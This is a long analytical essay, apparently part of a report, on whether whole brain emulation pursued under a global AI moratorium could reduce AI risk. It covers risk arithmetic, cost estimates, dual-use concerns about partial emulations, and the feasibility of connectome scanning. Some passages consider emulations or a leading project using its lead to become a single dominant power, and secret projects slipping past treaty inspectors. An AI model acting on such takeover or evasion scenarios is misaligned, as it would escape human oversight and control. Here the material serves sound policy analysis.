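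They also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This seems to count against waiting decades for it, unless chips stop improving in the meantime. The MIRI draft agreement would also stop research into better AI chips, and if that worked, the first emulations would run on hardware not much faster than today's. A moratorium on training alone would be worse in this respect, because emulation might then arrive when there was already enough computing power to run huge numbers of very fast copies.

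### Two dangerous transitions

Even if the first emulations behaved well, people could still build engineered AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in a part summarized by the online reading group post *Superintelligence 27*. He argued that mature engineered AI would be more powerful than emulation and would make it obsolete for almost everything except preserving particular people. Emulation wouldn't make engineered AI obsolete, so if emulation comes first, the world may have to go through two dangerous transitions instead of the one it might face if engineered AI came first.

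Suppose that p is the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that engineered AI does so later, given that the world got through the arrival of emulations. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if engineered AI arrives without any emulations. Emulation is the safer route only if

p + (1 − p)q < r.

Suppose also that having emulations would halve the risk from engineered AI, so that q = r/2. If r is 10%, emulation is worth having first only if its risk is below about 5%. If r is 50%, its risk can be as high as 33%, and if r is 90%, as high as 82%. These numbers are only illustrative. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without numbers, that putting emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about whether biological humans could manage the arrival of AI.

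He also doubted that p would be small. He expected researchers to produce a cruder emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, before they could copy a person faithfully. Even a faithful copy of a good person might behave unpredictably when somebody enhanced it and gave it the chance to take over the world.

Bostrom did think that AI's arrival would probably go better if emulations came first. Fast, numerous emulations would narrow the gap between the AI and its overseers, although he didn't give this much weight because the gap could still be wide. He put more emphasis on the extra time for safety work, which Salamon also described. In his example, a six-month lead and emulations running 100,000 times faster than a brain would give 50,000 subjective years. Salamon added that emulations are a relatively known quantity, so people could design more of the safety measures before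 the technology existed. But when Bostrom considered the two risks together, he found it very unclear which order was safer.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more favourable to emulation. He compares it with AI engineered from the ground up and with neuromorphic AI, which borrows loosely from the brain. He accepts that engineered AI would probably follow emulation, but still prefers that emulation come first. He argues that emulations would keep human safeguards such as compassion, and that minds that think faster and better than ours would be more likely to build engineered AI safely. Bostrom and Eth therefore agree that q is lower than r. They disagree about whether the improvement is large enough to justify p, and neither had any data to estimate it.

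If governments can hold a halt for decades, the alternative to emulation becomes engineered AI built after decades of safety work, rather than in a hurry by today's companies, so r should be lower. If the halt reduced r from 50% to 20%, for example, and emulations would still halve it, the acceptable risk from emulation would fall from 33% to about 11%. The better the moratorium works, the less reason there is to make emulation its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that r will hardly fall however long present-day humans work on the problem, because they can't tell when they have solved it. That would be a good reason to accept an additional transition, but it mostly doesn't apply for someone who expects steady progress during a halt.

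### A ban that outlasts emulation

Supporters could avoid the later transition by keeping the ban on engineered AI after emulation succeeds. The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would stay in force by default, since its suggested conditions for ending don't include the success of emulation. It would probably also apply to the emulations. The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which describes an emulated person fairly well. It also bars the parties from building superintelligence "by any means", and defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One emulation running at human speed wouldn't meet that definition, but a large group of very fast ones might, so the coalition would already have legal grounds for limiting the speed and number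 of emulations.

Enforcing the ban on engineered AI would become harder, though. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies partly on how few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work. But anyone with enough computers could copy a single emulated AI researcher 5,000 times. The treaty also depends on whistleblowers, and a secret project staffed by copies of one loyal person might not have any.

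Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before any AI can automate a large part of AI research. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people use finished models as well as what they train, which requires more invasive monitoring. An emulated AI researcher would be that kind of system. Inspectors would need to know what every emulation was working on. If emulations are people, this would mean monitoring their thoughts more closely than most governments monitor anyone's.

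The coalition could try to do this itself. Its technical body can redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any member can block approval. If China or the United States had the first emulations, it might well veto limits on them. Striking a data centre, the treaty's last resort, would also be much more serious if the building housed thousands of emulated people, who might think fast enough to prepare for an attack.

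The alternative is to let emulations enforce the pause. They could watch for violations without getting tired, and Shulman allows that closely coordinated groups of them might solve cooperation problems that human governments fail to solve. Bostrom imagined the leading project using its head start to become the single dominant power, which would then have unlimited time to work on safe AI. But a group of emulations that can prevent AI research everywhere on Earth can probably prevent anything else it dislikes, and the people who rank a moratorium above uploads fear that kind of power. Salamon listed totalitarianism among the stable states the world could end up in.

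If humans enforced the ban and emulations worked slowly under supervision, the plan would depend much less on the emulations' virtue and more on governments, which would have to maintain the ban even after emulation succeeded. If emulation took forty years and the emulated researchers then needed another twenty to solve alignment, the ban would have to last sixty years.

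## The case that emulation is a poor bet

A sixty-year global ban would be a large sacrifice, so it matters how valuable emulation would be. Some critics expect emulations to arrive too late and be too expensive to reduce the risk from AI. Others think the research itself is dangerous, because AI developers would use its early results long before anyone had a complete emulation.

In a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong user djbinder argues that emulation would be late and costly. The ideas are djbinder's, but Claude, an Anthropic AI model, helped with the main text and wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the calculations. djbinder calls the estimates rough, and several could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

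### Too late and too expensive

djbinder expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. For emulation, djbinder relies on a forecast in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* of a first human emulation by the late 2040s, with a possible delay of another twenty to fifty years. On djbinder's reading, even that forecast is for a generic emulation that can't learn. AGI would therefore almost certainly come first. It could then speed up emulation research enormously, but researchers would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test their methods on mice and scan a human brain. djbinder thinks this would take six months at the very least and probably more than a year, during which engineered AI would keep improving.

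djbinder doubts that emulations could ever catch up. Evolution had to build the brain from slow chemistry, and much of what the brain does has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit these inefficiencies. On djbinder's figures, an hour of an emulated expert's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the living expert's, and AI would be cheaper still.

Developers might reduce the cost by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. djbinder guesses that this could work for imitating the next few seconds of behaviour. But to capture how someone's beliefs change over several years, developers might have to run the full emulation through years of experience to produce the training data. That would be slow and expensive, and it might wrong the emulated person. The smaller network might also be only a simulation of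 the person, which would defeat the purpose of copying a brain.

So emulations would need to be useful for something that only a human can do. The most common suggestion is to copy trusted people and have the copies work on safety at high speed. Salamon imagined emulations running a thousand times faster than a brain, but djbinder expects about five times at most. On djbinder's figures, 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027 could run about fifty copies. Another suggestion is to enhance an emulation until it becomes an aligned superintelligence, but djbinder thinks this would be harder to do safely than improving an AI whose structure the developers control. Researchers could also study an emulation to learn about human values, but they can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have learned a good deal about human values from human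 writing.

djbinder also questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model, and by then they will have put far more effort into aligning and testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this comparison, since they think nobody can tell whether the effort has worked.

A global moratorium removes much of djbinder's argument, and djbinder concedes that it is the most favourable case for emulation. But the timing matters, because djbinder mostly has in mind a halt to further development once AGI exists, so that AGI can help finish the emulations. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI before it can automate much of AI research. Under their treaty, emulations wouldn't have to compete with AGI, but the people developing them wouldn't have its help. The emulations would compete mainly with living people, and one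 emulated researcher would cost about as much as a hundred living ones. To be worth the money, the emulations would need to do something that those hundred people couldn't, such as improve their own brains.

### A slightly wrong person

djbinder's worry about faulty emulations applies whether or not governments halt AI. People who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but small chemical changes can noticeably affect mood and memory. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. djbinder concludes that the update rules must be quite exact. An emulation whose rules were slightly wrong would probably still make sense when it spoke, but it would drift away from the original person much as someone might after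 years on a drug. At worst, djbinder writes, it might be "effectively drunk or insane".

This is an argument by analogy, and the examples vary a lot in severity. Many people do demanding work while taking antidepressants. A team might well accept an emulated mathematician who was a little flatter emotionally than the original, but not one who couldn't form new memories. No one has built an emulation that learns, so the size of the errors is unknown.

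Faults in an emulation could also be hard to notice. Soares likes emulation partly because it has clear criteria for success, and an inspector could compare a model with a real brain. But an emulation with faulty update rules might pass every test that lasts a few minutes and then change over several months. The inspector couldn't check it against the original person over those months, because the scanning methods that djbinder considers would destroy the brain. She could compare it with its earlier self, but people also change, so she would have to decide which changes were normal.

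An early moratorium makes this problem worse. djbinder thinks finding the update rules may require AI capabilities close to AGI, for example to improve simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. Without that help, researchers would depend more on slow laboratory experiments and might be tempted to settle for rules that were nearly right.

### What $100 million would buy

djbinder estimates how much good $100 million would do if someone spent it on emulation before AGI. The money helps only if governments impose a moratorium, emulations turn out to be useful, and the time it saves lets researchers finish just before the moratorium would have collapsed.

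| Step | djbinder's estimate |
|---|---|
| Emulations are useful in principle | 10% |
| World politics allows a moratorium, given that they are | 10% |
| Time saved by $100 million | 0.3 months |
| Chance that this much time makes the difference | 0.3% |
| Reduction in existential risk if it does | 10 percentage points |

The first two steps give a 1% chance of a world in which emulations are useful and a moratorium is possible. The whole calculation is then

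0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

so $100 million would reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by about three in a million. Smaller donations do better per dollar. djbinder thinks $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, while $1 billion would save only half a month.

The estimate of 0.3 months depends heavily on djbinder's assumption that AGI will redo most of the earlier research better and then complete an emulation in about twelve months. On that assumption, most of what people learn beforehand won't matter. If AGI is ten years away, for example, the field might spend $600 million by then and bring emulation only two months closer. A donor who gave $100 million would deserve credit for about 15% of those two months, or 0.3 months.

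If governments stopped AI before AGI, earlier emulation research would keep its value. djbinder estimates that $1 billion is 10 to 50 times current yearly spending on emulation, so $100 million equals one to five years of spending. On that estimate, $100 million could save one to five years instead of nine days. This is probably too generous, because such a small field can't grow quickly and governments that wanted emulation might spend billions anyway.

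But the wait would also be much longer. In djbinder's model of a moratorium that might collapse, the money's usefulness depends on the fraction of the building time it saves. The estimate there is a saving of 0.3 months out of twelve, or 2.5%. If emulation took forty years without AGI, saving one to five years would be 2.5% to 12.5%. An early halt would therefore let the money save 40 to 200 times as much calendar time as in djbinder's estimate, but would make it only one to five times as useful.

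The 10% chance that emulations are useful also partly assumes AGI, because djbinder counts them as useful only if nobody could get the same benefits more cheaply. Without AGI, the cheaper option is to employ living researchers. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that those researchers can't solve alignment should assign a higher probability, at least for emulations that can improve themselves.

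Someone deciding how to use an existing moratorium can leave out djbinder's 10% chance of getting one. With forty years of work ahead and djbinder's other guesses unchanged, $100 million would reduce existential risk by 3 to 15 in 100,000, which is ten to fifty times djbinder's result. This estimate still relies on the guess that timely emulations would cut the risk by ten percentage points, which djbinder calls generous and very poorly constrained.

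### How partial success could help AI developers

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a more serious criticism than that the research would waste money. The post accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful and probably worth its risks, but objects that researchers would have to produce partial emulations first.

A partial emulation captures some of what makes brains powerful without capturing a whole brain. A program that accurately predicted the behaviour of one neuron over a long time would count, even though it couldn't speak or think. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will probably master the parts gradually. The author expects AI developers to combine whatever works with machine learning to build a more capable AI that has no special reason to share human values.

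Most emulation projects would try a mouse before a human. While they worked on the next animal, someone else could copy the emulated mouse's cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning. They could then make it many times larger and train it like any other AI. A commenter replied that even a chimpanzee running at many times normal speed would probably be better aligned than a future language model. But that alignment doesn't help much if other people can train the copied brain for their own purposes.

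Emulation researchers might also create something inhuman by accident. Where they don't understand part of the brain, they can train a neural network to fill the gap, but training a network to be useful is much easier than making it work as a human brain does. In one imagined case, an emulation behaves just like a person for thirty seconds and then gradually turns into a stranger kind of mind.

Leaving out the update rules would avoid some of the danger, because those rules probably contain much of what AI developers would want. But the author thinks an emulation that stays human for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. A single secret project could in principle share nothing until it had a complete emulation, but the author considers this implausible because such a large project would take many years and need many kinds of specialists.

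The author admits to forming these opinions recently and not being a neuroscientist. Still, the argument starts from a fairly modest premise, that copying some of the brain's abilities is easier than copying all of them. Its other premise, that AI developers could use these partial copies, is more doubtful. One commenter pointed out that we can already read every activation in a language model and still don't understand how it thinks, so a detailed copy of a brain might not reveal how the brain thinks either. But developers with a working copy of some brain tissue could try enlarging and training it without understanding it, as they largely do with neural networks today.

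Bostrom made a related argument in *Superintelligence*. He worried that a push for emulation might lead first to neuromorphic AI. Developers could build it from pieces they had copied but didn't understand, so it might be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% with AI designed from scratch, 30% with emulation and 60% with neuromorphic AI. A push for emulation would then reduce the risk only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of producing emulations rather than neuromorphic AI. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

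### Whether brain research speeds up AI

djbinder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. In this calculation, neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

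The 3% comes partly from a list of twenty important advances in deep learning. By djbinder's count, neuroscience strongly influenced only two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for recognizing images. It had a weak connection to another five and no meaningful connection to the other thirteen, including the transformer design behind today's language models.

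The net-harm post's author accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but thinks this is because scientists haven't yet learned enough about the brain. If so, an average based on past neuroscience would understate the effect of a project that discovered how brains learn. djbinder allows for a sudden breakthrough at the upper end of the range, but treats emulation research as an ordinary share of the field. The estimate is therefore more convincing for a project that makes little progress than for one that nearly succeeds.

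djbinder calls a day negligible, but the expected benefit is tiny too. If postponing AGI by a year would reduce existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would do more harm than the three-in-a-million benefit would do good. Most people who want a moratorium presumably value an extra year much more highly than that. By djbinder's own numbers, then, they have a reason not to fund emulation research before a halt, however slight its effect on AI.

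In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023) defends part of the research. In his view, the cortex and several other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives, including human social instincts. He wants scientists to understand the drives before the learning algorithms, because otherwise AI developers might have a powerful brain-like learner and no idea how to make it compassionate.

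Byrnes argues that connectomes would help if researchers mapped the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has already learned, much as the trained weights of a neural network do, and gives only indirect evidence about how it learned. Scientists have also studied the cortex heavily. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small, peculiar circuits, most of them little studied, so researchers would learn far more from cheap maps of these regions.

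In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne similarly argue for more ambitious brain mapping. Existing maps of cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Marblestone and Payne hope AI developers could learn from those structures how to design better reward functions, the signals that tell a system what to pursue during training.

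This is a good defence of connectomics but a weak defence of emulation. Byrnes himself expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could also build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would probably do that before anyone finished an emulation. He thinks that, at best, scientists who already had complete human connectomes stored on a computer might finish an emulation at nearly the same time. A defender of connectomics, commenting on the net-harm post, agreed with its main point about projects that aim at full human emulations.

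Byrnes also suggested that emulations could fill the economic role of engineered AI, which would make a ban easier to maintain. The first emulations are unlikely to do so at the costs djbinder estimates, because few employers would pay for one when they could hire a hundred people for the same money.

### Emulation research during a moratorium

One commenter on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* thought its argument would be irrelevant under a ban on AI. The commenter reasoned that if governments ban AI research, nobody can use discoveries leaked from emulation research, and if they don't, AI companies will build superintelligence anyway. The author replied that a long pause is hard to maintain partly because people keep discovering better algorithms, often with little computing power. Emulation research would add to those discoveries and make the pause harder to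 maintain.

A moratorium would remove the largest customers for discoveries about the brain, because companies couldn't legally use such a discovery to train frontier models, however good it was.

A secret project could still use such a discovery, and inspectors who can count chips can't easily tell who has read a paper. The limits on computing would also make better methods especially valuable. An undeclared cluster just below the draft's limit would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If a discovery about how brains learn made training ten times more efficient, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

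The moratorium would also change djbinder's estimate of a day. Neuroscience contributes little to AI progress today partly because so many people are improving AI directly, and the draft would restrict much of that work. If it did not also restrict emulation research, studies of how brains learn might become one of the main legal sources of new ideas for AI. Their effect would still be small in absolute terms if AI developers can learn little from the brain, but they would account for a much larger share of all progress.

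Discoveries that nobody used during the moratorium would also remain available afterwards. If the moratorium collapsed after twenty years with emulation half finished, AI companies could immediately apply twenty years of brain research, using all the computing power the treaty had kept from them. Supporters of the plan would have no emulations to help manage the AI development that followed.

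## Scanning a human brain

The length of any moratorium meant for emulation would depend partly on how quickly people could scan a human brain. The scan has to record the connectome and probably some of the chemistry at each synapse. Scientists have already mapped the wiring of fruit flies, and broadly the same steps should work on a person. But a human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, and its thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

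### From a brain to a wiring diagram

All the methods that can resolve every synapse destroy the brain. In the procedure that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, technicians first fix the tissue by pumping in chemicals that preserve its structure as the animal dies. They then remove the brain and cut it up so that chemicals can soak through each piece and many microscopes can image the pieces in parallel. Pieces about a millimetre thick give good results, though larger brains are harder to cut cleanly. A human brain would yield about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks.

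For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out under an electron beam. A diamond knife can then cut the tissue block into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some microscopes send the beam through each section, while others repeatedly scan the surface of the block and remove a thin layer. Both methods produce a stack of greyscale images. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* (2025) reports that the stack for one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex had 25,000 layers.

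Expansion microscopy uses ordinary light, which can't distinguish features less than about 250 nanometres apart, so researchers enlarge the tissue. They form a gel throughout a slice, treat the proteins so that they can move apart, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After a second round of swelling, the tissue can be 16 to 24 times its original size in each direction. A dye that sticks to all proteins shows the outlines of the cells, and fluorescent antibodies mark particular kinds of protein. The process takes four or five days. At 16-fold expansion, a human brain would become about five cubic metres of gel.

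Software then aligns the images and works out which neuron each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) belongs to. Separately cut blocks are hard to join because some tissue is missing at the seams. Michal Januszewski of Google says in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) that his team filled the gaps with a generative AI model, so that the tracing software could mostly ignore them. The filled-in tissue is a guess, and a human brain cut into 1.2 million blocks would have about 3.6 million seams.

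The last step is proofreading, in which people look for and correct places where the software has split one neuron into several pieces or merged parts of different neurons. Even very rare errors matter because axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are long. With images 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them. If the software loses the axon between two neighbouring images with probability e, it follows the whole millimetre with probability (1 − e)^50,000. For that probability to be 90%, e has to be about two in a million, or about two in a hundred million for an axon ten centimetres long.

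### Resolution and chemistry

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and researchers usually want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres to trace the fibres between synapses. Electron microscopes can easily do this, but expansion microscopy has only recently come close. In 2025 a team published LICONN, an expansion microscopy method that resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. This is barely fine enough for the thinnest axons, but the team reconstructed neurons in samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects do.

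Expansion microscopy shows chemistry much better than electron microscopy does. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) that an electron microscope image of a synapse may be compatible with many strengths of response, including none. For some kinds of neuron, though, the size of a synapse and the types of cell it connects predict a good part of its strength, and software can infer from the images which neurotransmitter a neuron releases. But different receptor proteins look alike in these images, and researchers can label only one or two proteins in each section.

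Researchers can label many more proteins in expanded tissue. The LICONN team marked proteins on both sides of the synapse, which let them distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it. They also marked gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells that are usually hard to find with an electron microscope. Other expansion protocols can show about 20 proteins.

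Collecting this information takes time because a microscope can distinguish only about four to six labels in one pass. Twenty proteins would need four or five passes over the same tissue. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, warns in his essay for Asimov Press that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels. At five per pass, two hundred labels would take forty passes, and the tissue might not survive that much washing and staining. Software might reduce the number of labels needed. The LICONN team trained a model to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and it did well on tissue that wasn't in its training data.

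### Counting scope-years

A convenient unit for the size of a scanning project is the scope-year, one microscope running for one year.

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones. In bursts they can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the average at 100 to 200 million once downtime and changes of sample are included. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometres. At 200 million voxels per second, it would take

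5 × 10^17 / (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 80 years. Twenty microscopes could therefore scan a mouse brain in four years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take 80 × 2,400 = 192,000 scope-years, and twice that at the lower average speed. There is a lot of room for improvement here, since even at the higher speed the microscope runs at only about 6% of its peak rate.

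The LICONN team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours on a standard light microscope. Running all year, the same microscope would cover

0.001 × 8,760 / 6.5 ≈ 1.35 cubic millimetres.

A human brain would take about 900,000 scope-years at this rate, nearly five times as long as with electron microscopes.

The microscope causes the delay, not the expanded tissue, so faster optics would help. ExA-SPIM, a microscope that illuminates the sample with a thin sheet of light, already records voxels about 56 times as fast. If researchers could use it on tissue prepared as in LICONN, scanning a human brain would take 900,000 / 56, or about 16,000 scope-years. Nobody has shown that this combination works. ExA-SPIM's resolution is currently too low to trace every neuron, and increasing it may reduce the speed.

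| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy today | Expansion with faster optics (not yet shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels per second | 200 million | 17 million | 950 million |
| Mouse brain | 80 scope-years | 370 scope-years | 7 scope-years |
| Human brain | 190,000 scope-years | 900,000 scope-years | 16,000 scope-years |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | a few hundred thousand dollars | $175,000–250,000 |

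### What the microscopes would cost

Scanning the brain in a year would take 190,000 electron microscopes, which would cost about $100 billion at the lowest price in the table. The expansion route would take 16,000 light-sheet microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each. It is about 25 times cheaper because it needs about a twelfth as many microscopes, each at about half the price.

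Both figures are very rough. The 91-beam electron microscopes are among the expensive ones, and at $10 million each they would cost $1.9 trillion. But microscopes last several years, so a slower project could buy fewer. 4,000 light-sheet microscopes could do the same work over four years for $1 billion plus maintenance.

The $4 billion also leaves out workers, antibodies and data storage. At 10 nanometres, a human brain is 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, and with two bytes per voxel the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes. The world had about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. The best compression methods reduce such images 128-fold, to about 19 exabytes. Storing that at an ordinary cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $4.5 billion a year, although a project that bought its own disks would pay much less. Thirty colours of molecular labels would multiply the raw data by thirty.

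Schons also estimates that a first human connectome would cost $100 billion, but by a different method. He multiplies his estimate for a mouse by 1,000, keeps today's prices for microscopes and storage, and assumes almost fully automated proofreading, which doesn't exist yet. Later connectomes would cost tens of billions because the microscopes would already exist. His $100 billion is probably a better guide to the cost of a complete project than the $4 billion for microscopes.

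### The proofreading problem

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a report on what it would take to map a mouse brain. According to Schons, the report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and would make up more than 95% of the cost. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

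A human connectome would be out of the question at anything like this rate. When researchers mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that is

86 × 10^9 × 3.5 ≈ 300 billion hours,

or 150 million people working full-time for a year. At $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading, the bill would be $3 trillion.

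Some neurons would take less time than this, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. Others would take much longer. The human sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick, so most long axons left it almost immediately and nobody had to trace them further. Proofreading just the nearby part of one large mouse neuron's axon takes about 40 hours.

To bring the bill for a human brain down to $1 billion, proofreaders could work only 100 million hours in total, or about four seconds per neuron. Software would have to cut their work to 1/3,000 of what it is now. The cut might be slightly smaller if an emulation could tolerate some wiring errors, but nobody knows how many.

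PATHFINDER, a tool that Google Research announced in 2025, is a large step in this direction. It generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons, and a second model, trained on neurons that people have checked, evaluates whether each result has a plausible shape. In a preprint, its developers report that it lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue per hour. Zanichelli and colleagues note that other teams still have to confirm this on other datasets.

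An 84-fold saving would cut the Wellcome estimate for proofreading a mouse brain from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million. It would cut the total for a human brain from 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion, which would still cost $36 billion. (Schons gives the tool's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If he means hours of human work, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion.) Software would have to improve on PATHFINDER about 36-fold to reach four seconds per neuron.

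Labelling each neuron with a barcode could avoid much of the tracing. The nonprofit E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins, so that each neuron makes its own combination. Antibodies then make the combination visible as a colour code. If a damaged section interrupts an axon, software can match the codes on either side of the gap instead of following the fibre through every image.

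With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, codes. A human brain has about 80 billion neurons, so more than two thousand would share each code. But most of those would be far apart, and confusion is most likely when two connected neurons have the same code. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would affect about 10 million neurons, many of which software could still tell apart by their position.

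Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells, and the proteins also have to spread evenly along each axon. Neurons must be alive to make the proteins, so a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before the scan. Volunteers would have to agree to much more than donating their brains after death, so barcodes may help with mice long before people.

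Schons found brain emulation absurd when he read the Wellcome figures in 2023, but he now thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. That is 70 to 200 times cheaper than the Wellcome estimate. Elsewhere in the same essay, he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems easier to defend, since proofreading with PATHFINDER alone could cost most of $100 million.

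The three methods also don't yet form a single working process. PATHFINDER's developers tested it on electron microscope images, while E11 Bio uses its barcodes with expanded tissue. The LICONN team successfully used tracing software from electron microscopy, so PATHFINDER may also work on expanded tissue. For now, the $100 million figure is better treated as a target than as a firm price.

The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to about $100 for recent projects on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the larger report, shows the trend continuing to about $1 by 2030, which would put a human connectome within a budget of $100 billion. But the fall to $100 took almost forty years, and reaching $1 by 2030 would require a further hundredfold fall in about five. The trend also combines data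 from different species, and mouse neurons are far harder to trace than those of a fly or a young fish. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

### Connectomes in 2026

As of September 2026, the fruit fly was still the most complex animal with a complete connectome. Nobody had completed one for a mouse, or even for a zebrafish larva.

That month biologists at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and computer scientists at Google published a map of a male fly's central nervous system. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* (2026), and more than 300 million synapses. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* (2026) reports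 that the work took about four years and that people repeatedly checked the software's output. Zanichelli and colleagues already counted this map as finished in 2025, so its publication is little evidence of progress over the past year. A human brain is about 30 million times the volume of a fly's.

The zebrafish larva is likely to be the first vertebrate with a whole-brain connectome. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Software has traced the neurons, and Schons expected people to finish the proofreading in 2026. The September news reports still described the connectome as work in progress.

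The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers the cubic millimetre of visual cortex with the 25,000 layers, about 0.2% of the brain. Superinteressante reports that more than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years and that the data fill 1.6 petabytes. People have fully proofread only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons's five-year project, if it started now, would finish before 2033.

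The largest scanned sample of human brain tissue is less than a millionth of a whole brain. Its first release contained about 16,000 cells, and people had proofread 104 of them.

### What a crash programme could buy

Fixed tissue doesn't change, so a project can divide it among as many microscopes as it can afford. Kording and colleagues contrast this with recording from living brains, where scattered light and heat from lasers limit how much anyone can measure at once. If the scan takes 16,000 microscope-years, 1,600 fast light-sheet microscopes would finish it in ten years, 16,000 in one year, and 64,000 in three months.

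Governments that wanted to finish the scan in one year would first have to build microscope factories, because manufacturers now make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. Preparing the tissue would take roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work per block, depending on the number of staining rounds. For 1.2 million blocks, that is 1.8 to 3 million hours, or a year's work for about 900 to 1,500 full-time workers. The microscopes would produce about 600 terabits of image data per second before compression, but large data centres already move more than that internally. A rich country could do all of this. A moratorium that lasted for decades would also allow a slower and cheaper scan, as long as the AI tracing tools remained legal.

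More money would do much less to shorten the stages before the scan. Engineers would have to show that fast optics can resolve the thinnest axons in expanded tissue, and chemists would have to find labels that survive many rounds of staining. They could try several approaches at once, but each attempt takes days of chemistry, then imaging and analysis, and the next experiment often depends on the last one's result. Even if everything worked, preparing the tissue for a whole brain would take at least several weeks.

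Researchers would also want to practise on mice. With the faster optics, a mouse brain would take about seven scope-years, so a hundred microscopes could image one in less than a month. Learning whether the images contained the right information would take longer, because someone would have to build a model from them and compare it with living mice. If researchers scanned a human first, they might discover that the emulation needed a protein nobody had labelled, and they couldn't go back to label it because the brain would be gone.

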